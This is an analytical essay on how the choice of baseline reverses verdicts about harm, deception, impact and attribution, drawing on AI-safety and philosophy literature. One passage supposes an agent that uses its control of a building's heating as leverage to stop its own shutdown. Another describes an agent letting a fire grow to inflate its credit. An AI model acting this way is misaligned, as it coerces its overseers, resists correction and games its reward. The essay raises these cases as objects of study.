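Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, then by this measure the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that giving no treatment is a better comparison here. This works if somebody changes the default to suit the question, but an automated system with one built-in default would still score the reaction as zero harm.

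Beckers and colleagues also want a principled way to choose which effects to hold fixed. They think "no treatment" is a bad default for judging the two treatments, because it implies that a hospital harms nobody if it treats nobody.

Richens and colleagues object in turn that a definition based on the default utility can miss a harm. Suppose Alice steals $100 from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him $100. If the default utility is the amount he started with, Bob isn't below it, so the theft doesn't count as harming him.

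They also argue that the causal test classifies too many cases as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier is shot. A rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed him, even though he would have died either way.

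Their other complaint is about treatment 1, which never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment. They say doctors would call it less effective for some patients rather than harmful.

### Avoiding harm with a badly chosen default

Richens and colleagues turn their definition into an objective for AI systems:

*V = U − λ · h*

The weight λ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. In a test of this approach on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default, lowering the dose from the most effective level could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

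A system maximising V provably never chooses an action if another offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. But the proof holds for any default action, so it gives no protection against a bad default.

Suppose treatment 2 is the only treatment available and the default is no treatment. Treatment 2 saves 40% of all patients, who would otherwise have died, and kills 10%, who would otherwise have lived. The system will use it only if λ is below 3. At λ = 10, one of the values in the aripiprazole experiment, the system would leave everyone untreated, and half would die, compared with a fifth if everyone were treated. Beckers and colleagues connect this to a debate in medicine, where Dawid and Senn defend treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl would give harm extra weight.

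If both treatments are available and treatment 2 is the default, any positive λ makes the system choose treatment 2. It would avoid harm as its designer defined it, but kill 10% of patients who would have recovered untreated.

A bad default can also make a system too cautious. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. If the default is to leave the investment alone and λ is 15, the assistant adds the $10. If the default is to cancel, any shortfall below $80 counts as harm by the assistant. The $10 trade then has an expected harm of about $27, which is multiplied by λ to give a penalty of about $400, so the assistant cancels. Richens and colleagues had used the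 same example to criticise assistants that cancel to avoid risk.

Default utilities can cause the same trouble. Beckers and colleagues compare a medication that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with surgery that either cures the patient (1) or kills them (0). If the default is full health, a system that minimises expected harm chooses surgery whenever the risk of death is below half. If the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm, and the system never chooses surgery, however small the risk. They defend this result for a patient who is used to the medication and finds it good enough, but it would be a poor one for a patient who badly wants to be cured.

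Neither side gives a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever applies the definition, and note that it can depend on a person's role. If a doctor has a duty to give treatment 1, that treatment is the default and failing to give it harms 30% of patients. For a passer-by with no such duty, the default is inaction, so doing nothing harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about the default, as a hospital and a bereaved family might when an AI system has missed a tumour.

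*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines harm in safety specifications for AI systems relative to a default utility, which it describes as the expected or "normal" utility in the situation. In a hospital where patients normally have poor outcomes, a system built to that specification could produce equally poor outcomes without registering any harm.

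## When a change of baseline reverses the verdict

Making treatment 2 the default reversed the ranking of two treatments by harm, but reward shaping did not change the ranking of an agent's policies, because the baseline enters the two calculations differently. In the formulas below, V(a) is the value of the outcome under option a, and b is the value of the baseline.

### When the baseline cancels

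Suppose someone ranks options by how far each one's value exceeds the same fixed baseline. The baseline then drops out:

*(V(a₁) − b) − (V(a₂) − b) = V(a₁) − V(a₂)*

This is why the car seller's four options kept their order when the comparison switched from silence to full disclosure.

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every option's value also preserves the order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show this for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. They measured the effects on a small image classifier in four ways. Two of the measures, the loss and the soft margin, gave the same ranking of the training examples because one is a strictly monotonic function of the other. The other two gave significantly different rankings.

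Transforming the scores before adding them up can change the ranking. On GRPO's arcsine scale, for example, an update that lowered a model's average accuracy counted as an improvement.

### Outcomes between two baselines

Words like "harmful" and "deceptive" need more than a ranking, because they depend on whether the difference is above or below zero. Two baselines b₁ and b₂, with b₁ the lower, give opposite signs exactly when

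*b₁ < V(a) < b₂*

The patient's score of 5 lies between 3 and 6, and the voter's support of 0.65 lies between 0.60 and 0.70. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the sign of a difference to identify harm. Action a harms any individual for whom Y(a) − Y(a′) < 0, where Y is that person's outcome, even if a does better than a′ on average. The same person may fare worse under a than under one alternative action but better than under another.

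Using a threshold other than zero only changes the value at which the verdict flips. Statistical significance is one such threshold, and it helps explain the disputed result about circuits for rare and common words. Under resample ablation, the circuits' advantage on their own words was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. An effect that close to the detection limit can easily lose significance when the ablation method changes.

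### Distance from the baseline

Marklund and colleagues point out that research on side effects uses baselines to measure an agent's impact, not to evaluate its performance. An impact measure often counts changes in either direction, so it depends on |V − b|. Consider two options with values 2 and 5:

| Baseline | Deviation of the option worth 2 | Deviation of the option worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
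| 6 | 4 | 1 |

The ranking reverses when the baseline passes 3.5, the midpoint between the two values. For the same reason, an intact vase counted as a deviation when the baseline was a world where the vase had broken.

A measure that counts only losses, max(b − V, 0), gives both options a penalty of 0 from the lower baseline, and penalties of 4 and 1 from the higher one. When a single number represents each option's value, this measure can produce a tie but never a reversal, because the better option never gets the larger penalty. It can produce a reversal when losses are added up over many people or states, as happened with the two treatments.

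### Baselines that the agent can move

If the baseline depends on what the agent did earlier, the agent may be able to improve its score by changing the baseline. Suppose two histories, h₁ and h₂, lead to the same final value V. Their scores differ by

*(V − b(h₁)) − (V − b(h₂)) = b(h₂) − b(h₁)*

For example, suppose an agent fights a fire early and 8 houses survive, when 7 would have survived without its last action. If it lets the fire grow first and 8 still survive, perhaps only 3 would have survived without its last action. Its credit for the last action then rises from 1 house to 5. The stepwise inaction baseline had the same weakness when it let an agent leave a door open without further penalty.

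Reward shaping also uses a baseline that depends on the agent's earlier actions, but this is safe if the potentials cancel over the whole episode.

### Parts that interact

When parts contribute separately, as in f = g(x₁) + h(x₂), replacing x₁ with x₁′ changes the output by g(x₁) − g(x₁′), whatever x₂ is. If the output is the product x₁ · x₂, the change is

*(x₁ − x₁′) · x₂*

The effect of x₁ now depends on whether x₂ has its actual value or its baseline value. Two hours of work add 2 to a worker's pay at a rate of 1, and nothing at a rate of 0. The two drones' contributions depended on each other in the same way. The total may stay almost the same while the amount attributed to each part changes, as happened with the refused loan applicant.

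### Comparing different agents or cases

Each agent or case may have its own baseline. Agent i then ranks above agent j only if

*Vᵢ − Vⱼ > bᵢ − bⱼ*

Robot A delivered two more parcels than robot B. If both had taken the standard route, A would have delivered three more than B, so B ranked higher when each robot was compared with how it would have done on that route.

Using each option as the baseline for the others can also make a ranking circular. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) warns that this can happen when people rank treatments by counterfactual harm. Suppose three patients would have these health scores:

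| Patient | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Choosing treatment A over B harms only Ben, while choosing B over A harms both Ann and Cara, so A looks safer than B. By the same reasoning, B looks safer than C, and C looks safer than A. The paper concludes that counterfactual harm is inadequate for making decisions when outcomes can take more than two values.

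The circle in this example comes from counting patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the harm rate, which is the share of people harmed, from the harm value, which is the expected loss. Ben loses 2 points under A compared with B, while Ann and Cara lose 1 point each under B compared with A, so A and B have the same harm value. In general,

*E[max(0, Y(B) − Y(A))] − E[max(0, Y(A) − Y(B))] = E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)]*

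Ranking each pair of treatments by harm value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their average outcomes, which can't be circular.

### When verdicts are stable

A verdict based on the sign of the difference between outcome and baseline stays the same if every candidate baseline is on the same side of the outcome. If the patient's score had risen to 8, the treatment would have been beneficial compared with both 3 and 6, though by different amounts. If the candidates are within δ of each other, any outcome more than δ from one of them differs from all of them in the same direction. A ranking by distance from the baseline stays the same if all the candidates are on the same side of the halfway point between the two outcomes being ranked, which is 3.5 in the example above.

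Some baselines are nearly equal, as zero and the mean were in most of the models tested for grammar units. In incentive analysis, if the graph lacks a certain path, the verdict can be the same whatever the baseline.

### This rather than that

Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* gives a general account of why causal claims change with the comparison. Schaffer argues that "c causes e" is short for "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*". The longer claim is true, roughly, if e\* would have happened had c\* happened.

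His example is a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station and "express" brings it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive rather than derail. Setting it to local rather than express caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, but it did not cause them to arrive rather than derail, because they would have arrived on express too. The causal claim therefore needs a baseline for the outcome as well as for the cause.

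Schaffer rejects the possible reply that all these causal claims are true and people simply mention the relevant ones, because people also deny the others. A detective investigating a crash may say that the drunk driver caused it and the poor road did not. If the claim about the road were true but irrelevant, it would seem out of place, but nobody would call it false. Schaffer admits that he can't yet explain how ordinary sentences supply both contrasts.

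The contrast can also change the direction of an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) gives philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's example that moderate smoking causes lung cancer relative to abstaining and prevents it relative to heavy smoking. The entry compares this to motion, where a passenger can truly be both still relative to the train and moving relative to the ground.

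### Facts or questions

On the contrastive view, one doctor can call a treatment harmful and another can call it beneficial without disagreeing about any fact. The first means "worse than before" and the second means "better than no treatment", and each can accept the other's claim once the comparison is stated. Doubt about whether asbestos caused Ted's cancer is different, because it concerns a fact.

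Li and colleagues ran experiments to separate disagreements caused by different baselines from those caused by approximation error. They used a model with a single best solution, so they could calculate each training example's influence accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them still gave different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, because these are different effects. When they compared approximate and accurate calculations of the same effect, any disagreement was an error in the approximation.

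People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which question to ask. A regulator and the maker of the savings app might agree that the customer would have bought the fund without the false deadline but not without the app, yet dispute which comparison the law requires. Pointing out that both statements are true would not help a court decide the case. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a talk on the subject, makes the related criticism that, except in the simplest cases, contrasts solve the puzzles about causation only with an account of which contrasts are admissible. It argues that context determines which ones are, and that contrasts are redundant once the context is clear.

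The same dispute arises over harm. Norcross replies to Eggleston in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that the standard account needs an alternative too, because a speaker applying it has to know what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and being inactive can differ from being absent. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, thinks Norcross's "appropriate alternative" is hard to specify and prefers a contrastive view that avoids the difficulty. But Carlson argues in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that the counterfactual account can't explain why harm matters to what people should do, and that making harm contrastive doesn't help.

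### The case against the contrastive view

In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) defend the traditional view that causation relates only a cause and an effect. On their account, c causes e if at least one relevant alternative to c would have led to a significantly different outcome. The circumstances and general norms determine which alternatives are relevant, regardless of who is speaking. The complete absence of c is always a relevant alternative, so moderate smoking causes a smoker's cancer if she would have stayed healthy by not smoking.

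They also argue that some examples offered for the rival view change the facts and not just the context. In one, an assassin shouts "Fire!" to his partner, and the victim hears it, ducks and survives. The shout made no difference if a crowd was already carrying the victim out of range, but it saved the victim's life if the assassins had plenty of time to aim. The answers differ because these are two different situations.

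That criticism doesn't apply to the patient, whose scores of 6, 5 and 3 are the same in both comparisons. Montminy and Russo's own test also leaves the choice of baseline open for most alignment claims. The test could show that the recommender made a difference to the voter's support, but not whether the recommender raised or lowered it, because support is 0.60 under one relevant alternative and 0.70 under another.

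Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, raises a different objection. Suppose someone says that Susan's throwing a rock rather than walking away caused a window to break, and adds that if she hadn't thrown the rock, she would have thrown a brick. Steglich-Petersen finds these statements contradictory, and infers that naming an alternative implies that it would have happened if the actual event hadn't. Céspedes (2015), in *A Defense of the Contrastive Theory of Causation*, disagrees, and Steglich-Petersen grants that his own argument is inconclusive because it depends on intuitions that Céspedes doesn't share.

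The objection has some force against baselines meant to describe what would otherwise have happened. If the voter would have switched to a competitor's feed, comparing her with someone who used no feed is misleading about what the recommender changed. The objection is much weaker when the baseline sets a standard. The car seller would never have disclosed everything, but a buyer can still complain that the remark about the brakes was misleading compared with full disclosure.

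### The nine cases compared

The table gives one comparison from each case. Most of these examples exist to show that baselines matter, so the number of reversals doesn't indicate how common they are in practice.

| Case | What is replaced | Usual baseline | Verdict | Rival baseline | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects: sushi | Everything the agent has done | Inaction since the start | A person eating the sushi is no deviation | Starting state | Yes, it is a deviation |
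| Delayed effects: open door | The agent's last action | Inaction for one step | Leaving the door open costs nothing | Inaction since the start | Yes, it incurs a penalty |
| Feature attribution: photo of a whale | The pixels | A black image | Black pixels get no credit | Images from the training data | Yes, they can get credit |
| Ablation: neuron circuits | The neurons' activity | Zero | Circuits matter most for their own task | Mean activity | No, the gap only changes size |
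| Reward design: GRPO | The answer being scored | Average of the whole group | The right answer beats the wrong ones | Average of the other answers | No, all advantages change by the same factor |
| Deception: noisy brakes | The seller's remark | Silence | The remark informs the buyer | Full disclosure | Yes, it misleads the buyer |
| Manipulation: news feed | The recommender | No feed | It raised the voter's support | Chronological feed | Yes, it lowered her support |
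| Incentives: recommended posts | The choice of posts | Moderate posts | There is an impact incentive on opinions | A rival's partisan posts | Yes, there is none |
| Harm: two treatments | The treatment given | No treatment | Treatment 2 does more harm than treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Yes, treatment 1 does more harm |

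## Candidates for a default baseline

The main candidates for a default baseline are doing nothing, what normally happens, what people are entitled to, and an average over many baselines.

### Doing nothing

An inaction baseline separates what an agent caused from what would have happened anyway, such as the person eating the sushi. But it works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. In Krakovna and colleagues' spilled coffee example, the car is on a winding road, so the stepwise inaction baseline is always a wreck. A measure that counts all changes even penalizes the agent for taking a bend safely, because an intact car differs from a wrecked one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

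Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah discussed a similar problem online, about what counts as an agent's impact on a person. Krakovna thought the natural comparison was with the agent doing nothing, while Shah preferred to compare with what the person had expected the agent to do. The two baselines usually give the same result. Nobody expects a stranger to steal their wallet, so a theft has a large impact on either view. But if all the other drivers on a road did nothing for a moment, they would crash and block it, so compared with stepwise inaction, they have a huge impact on a commuter just by continuing to drive. The commuter expected them to drive normally, so on Shah's view they have almost no impact.

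Krakovna replied that the comparison could start earlier, with the other drivers never leaving their garages. Shah answered that outside a training episode it isn't clear when inaction should start, and that compared with permanently empty roads, the commuter would always be suffering from being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour. Krakovna pointed out that Shah's baseline is a counterfactual too, because someone has to model the world unfolding as expected, and that people's expectations can be vague or contradictory. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn it into code. He had meant it as an account of what people find impactful, not as a penalty, and suspected there may be no natural baseline.

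Expectations would also make a poor baseline for a system with a bad record. If a chatbot has misled its customers for years, they may expect it to do so again, and compared with that expectation, its next misleading answer would have no impact.

### The paralysis argument

Treating inaction as special causes trouble in ethics too. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should try to do as little as possible.

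Their argument depends on effects that nobody can foresee. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people's journeys. Some of those people may conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born and goes on to affect others. Over generations, one trip could cause many fatal road accidents and prevent many others.

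The trip may save as many people as it kills, but people who hold the two beliefs can't simply treat the rescues as making up for the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for $1, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. On the usual versions of these beliefs, rolling the dice would be wrong. Staying at home also affects who lives and dies, but it counts as allowing deaths rather than killing.

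MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion absurd and treat it as a problem for the two beliefs, but they reject several ways to avoid it. One is to say that people don't do harm if it results from someone else's free choice, but that would excuse an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. Another is to ignore any effect whose probability is below a fixed threshold, but a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large when a million are. They think the most promising option is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the distant future.

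An AI objective can have the same structure. Richens and colleagues' objective, V = U − λ · h, subtracts an extra penalty for harm relative to a default action but adds no matching bonus for benefits. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and a designer adds up the harm over everyone affected. Suppose also that an errand is worth 10 points and has unforeseeable effects on 1,000 people, each equally likely to gain or lose one point. The gains and losses cancel on average, but the expected harm is 500. Even with λ at 0.1, the penalty is 50, which exceeds the errand's value, so the agent does nothing.

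Changing the deviation measure would solve this without changing the baseline. If the measure compares each person's average prospects with and without the errand, nobody's prospects change and the penalty is zero. But this measure would also assign no penalty to a deliberate gamble that was equally likely to save or kill the same person. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar defence of everyday actions, that such actions leave nobody worse off in expectation.

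### What normally happens

"Following the road" and Shah's proposal both replace inaction with something like normal behaviour. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) formalise this idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They extend a causal model by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are, though some pairs may be left unranked. When they test whether one event caused another, they consider only alternative worlds at least as normal as the actual one. The more normal the best of these alternatives is, the stronger the cause.

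Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote. The victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused this, since there was no poison. But the definition that Halpern and Hitchcock start from counts it as a cause, because it would have made a difference if the assassin had used the poison. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire where lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough, and where it seems reasonable to call both causes. Distinguishing the two cases therefore takes something beyond the equations, such as a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. People don't normally poison coffee, so the ranking excludes the world with poison and no antidote from the comparison.

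This approach handles the winding road well. A normal driver follows the road without spilling coffee, so spilling it is a deviation but taking the bend is not. But someone has to supply the ranking, and Halpern and Hitchcock designed their framework to represent different views of what is normal, not to choose between them. A modeller can treat either the system's starting condition or the way it would develop if undisturbed as normal. These options correspond roughly to the starting-state and inaction baselines, so the framework doesn't determine which of the two baselines to use.

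"Normal" can also mean frequent or approved. Halpern and Hitchcock think people often substitute one for the other, and acknowledge that this can do harm. Less than a hundred years ago, left-handed students often had to learn to write with their right hands, as if everyone should do what most people did. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) observes that Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking covers both senses and that they distinguish the two only informally.

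The speed limit on a street might be 30 while most people drive at 40. A penalty for deviating from normal driving would then push a self-driving car towards 40 if "normal" means frequent, but towards 30 if it means approved.

Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that norms make causation subjective. They reply that the equations of a causal model describe objective facts, while judgements about what caused a particular outcome help people assign responsibility, so it is appropriate for norms to influence those judgements. They also say that people can defend or criticise a choice of norms with reasons, as lawyers do. This works in court, where both sides can argue about the norms, but an agent in training has to use the ones its designer built in.

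### What people are entitled to

Another option is to use only the approved sense of "normal". Philosophers have explored this in debates about coercion, because threats and offers can have the same form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. A passerby who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one, so the travel agent is making an offer.

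In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick described this baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". His best-known example shows that this phrase is ambiguous. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, and it seems right to call it a threat.

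Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr suggested letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company that disconnects people for not paying would count as threatening them. Alan Wertheimer instead used a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than they ought to be, which often means that their rights would be violated. The proposal is coercive only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

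In *Coercion*, Kiener reports two main complaints about moral baselines. The first is that they are circular or explain things in the wrong order, since we might want to say a proposal is wrong because it is coercive, not the reverse. The second is that they give the wrong answer about legitimate threats. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even if the officer has every right to say it. Supporters reply that we need a moral baseline to explain why coercion can invalidate consent. Some philosophers, including Joel Feinberg, define coercion without a baseline, by how harmful the person finds the alternatives and how much pressure they feel.

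The circularity is a serious problem when an agent's own values are in doubt. Designers want definitions of harm and manipulation partly because they can't write down everything that people are owed, but a moral baseline requires that information. If the agent supplies it, the agent can excuse its own behavior. Suppose an agent controls a building's heating and promises to keep it on if the staff cancel a planned shutdown of the agent. This is a threat if the staff are entitled to heating, but the agent could call it an offer if it believes it owes them nothing. An agent that believed it had a right to keep running could even treat the shutdown order as a threat. The online post *extortion and trade negotiations* argues that extortion and trade negotiations are hard to tell apart in general, and its own definition depends on a default outcome.

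A moral baseline can still guide such an agent if people specify the entitlements independently, for instance through a law, a contract or a list of authorised changes. But laws, contracts and lists have gaps, where the agent would have no baseline. Evaluators can also judge the agent's behaviour against their own moral baseline.

### Averaging over baselines

The Shapley value avoids choosing one baseline by averaging over every group of players that might already be present. It is the only way of dividing credit that has all four of these properties:

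- The credits add up to the total.
- Players who make the same difference to every group get equal credit.
- A player who makes no difference to any group gets none.
- If two games are combined, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in the two games.

Suppose an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people get vaccinated. The reminders would have achieved nothing without the state's programme.

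| Baseline | Credit to the state | Credit to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| The other is absent | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| The other is present | 3,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3,250,000 | 250,000 |

If each party counted the vaccinations that would not have happened without it, together they would claim 4 million, although only 3.5 million took place. Their Shapley shares add up to 3.5 million.

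But someone still has to decide who the players are and what each player's absence means. If we count the state as ten separate agencies, all of them essential, the charity's share falls from 250,000 to about 45,000 and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although nobody has done anything differently. If the charity were absent from this campaign, it might have run a useful one elsewhere, which the table leaves out. Analysts make the same decisions in feature attribution when they group pixels or words into features and choose a distribution of substitute values.

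Shapley shares can sometimes help people choose between plans. Suppose twenty people can either work on a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or do separate projects worth 10 each. If everyone expects the others to join, each can claim to add 100 by joining, so they may all choose the joint project and produce 100 instead of 200. Their Shapley shares would be 5 each in the joint project and 10 each in separate ones, which favours the separate projects. But Shapley shares don't reliably identify the best action. In the example of the two drones, the Shapley share rewarded a flight that nobody needed.

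### What the impossibility results prove

None of these candidates works everywhere, and perhaps no baseline could. Several theorems about feature attribution seem relevant to that possibility, but they prove narrower claims.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that requiring attributions to add up to a model's output, without subtracting the output for a baseline, leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model always outputs 5, its features make no difference, so each should get an attribution of zero, but the attributions would have to add up to 5. If attributions must add up to something, they need a baseline, but the proof gives no reason to choose any particular one.

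Taimeskhanov and Garreau prefer to drop the requirement that attributions add up. In their simplest example, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others take every possible value, all weighted equally. This method needs no baseline input, but the equal weighting is still a choice.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, come closer to ruling out every baseline. They consider methods whose attributions add up to the difference from a baseline and, when features don't interact, treat each feature separately. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, both qualify. Suppose someone uses only a feature's attribution to decide between two claims about how the model responds to small changes in that feature. The theorem states that

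*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the second claim when it is true, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of keeping the first claim when it is true. Random guessing can reach the same limit.

For example, suppose a model whose only feature is income gives an applicant a score of 5 at her actual income and 3 at the baseline income. Her income must then get an attribution of 2, whether a small pay rise would increase or reduce her score.

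The theorem holds for any baseline that puts some weight outside the range of small changes being considered, so switching between such baselines doesn't help. It also assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network could. But the theorem concerns what people can reliably infer from an attribution, and the 2 still correctly accounts for the difference between the two scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the theorem as proof that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable, which goes further than the theorem does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know, then testing it directly by running the model many times. For example, the applicant's bank could enter a slightly higher income to find out what a pay rise would do.

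*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features. One model might use income and another savings, so a faithful ranking would change when one model replaces the other, whichever baseline is used.

None of these theorems rules out a baseline that satisfies everything people want from one. For side effects, Krakovna called it an open question whether any baseline could meet all the sensible criteria. But a simple argument does rule out some candidates. Suppose one agent has to air a house by leaving the front door open, and another has to go to the store and should close the door behind it. The house and the available actions are the same, so a baseline that ignores the task is the same for both agents, and so is the penalty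 for an open door. The difference in how the agents should act therefore has to come from the task reward or from a baseline that takes the task into account.

### Choosing a baseline for a purpose

There is no universal default baseline, but researchers can at least report which one they used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the question (the model and output, the features, and the baseline), the method (such as how it represents missing features and what approximations it makes) and the evidence (such as sanity checks and known weaknesses). Researchers who use one baseline should say what it is, such as zeros, an average or a blurred image, and those who use many should name the distribution and the number of samples.

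In the paper's example, the report for a credit model would state that the baseline is a sample of 1,000 training records. The paper argues that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their choice or if they present the result as the one true attribution. The proposed checklist isn't an agreed standard, and it doesn't include justifying the baseline or trying another. A lender could complete every item and still give a refused applicant a reason that would change with a different comparison group.

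A better justification comes from the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A doctor deciding whether to give a second dose should compare it with stopping after the first, because the patient has already had the first. A company choosing between a personalised feed and a chronological one should compare those two, though a regulator considering a ban needs to know what people would do with no feed. If the only aim is to pick the best option, the options can be compared directly, and any fixed baseline cancels out.

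For a given question, some baselines can be better than others. Geiger and colleagues, who wanted to know which parts of a medical scan show disease, define a perfect baseline as the same scan with only the diseased parts changed. They prove that integrated gradients then attributes the model's output only to those parts, and that the maximum error in the attributions shrinks as a baseline gets closer to this ideal. On artificial data where they knew the ideal baseline, attributions were best with that baseline, worse with generated healthy versions of the inputs, and worst with zeros.

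Looking at the decision helps less with claims about the past. A court asking whether an app manipulated a customer needs a legal or moral standard for what the app should have done, because it is no longer choosing what the app should do. That standard may depend on the purpose of the claim. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break a person's window unless that person commits murder. The threat may be serious enough to count as wrongful interference, but not to excuse the murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought several baselines are useful and the choice depends on what is at issue.

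When several baselines are reasonable for the comparison's purpose, researchers can report the conclusion under each. For the voter, they could report one comparison with no feed and another with a chronological feed. They should choose the baselines before they see the results, because otherwise they could report only those that suit them.

An agent in training needs a single penalty, so reporting several verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Using the largest penalty from several baselines may not help either. In the sushi example, the starting-state baseline penalises the agent if the person eats the sushi, and the inaction baseline penalises it for saving the sushi if the measure counts all changes. An agent that received the larger penalty would be penalised whatever it did.
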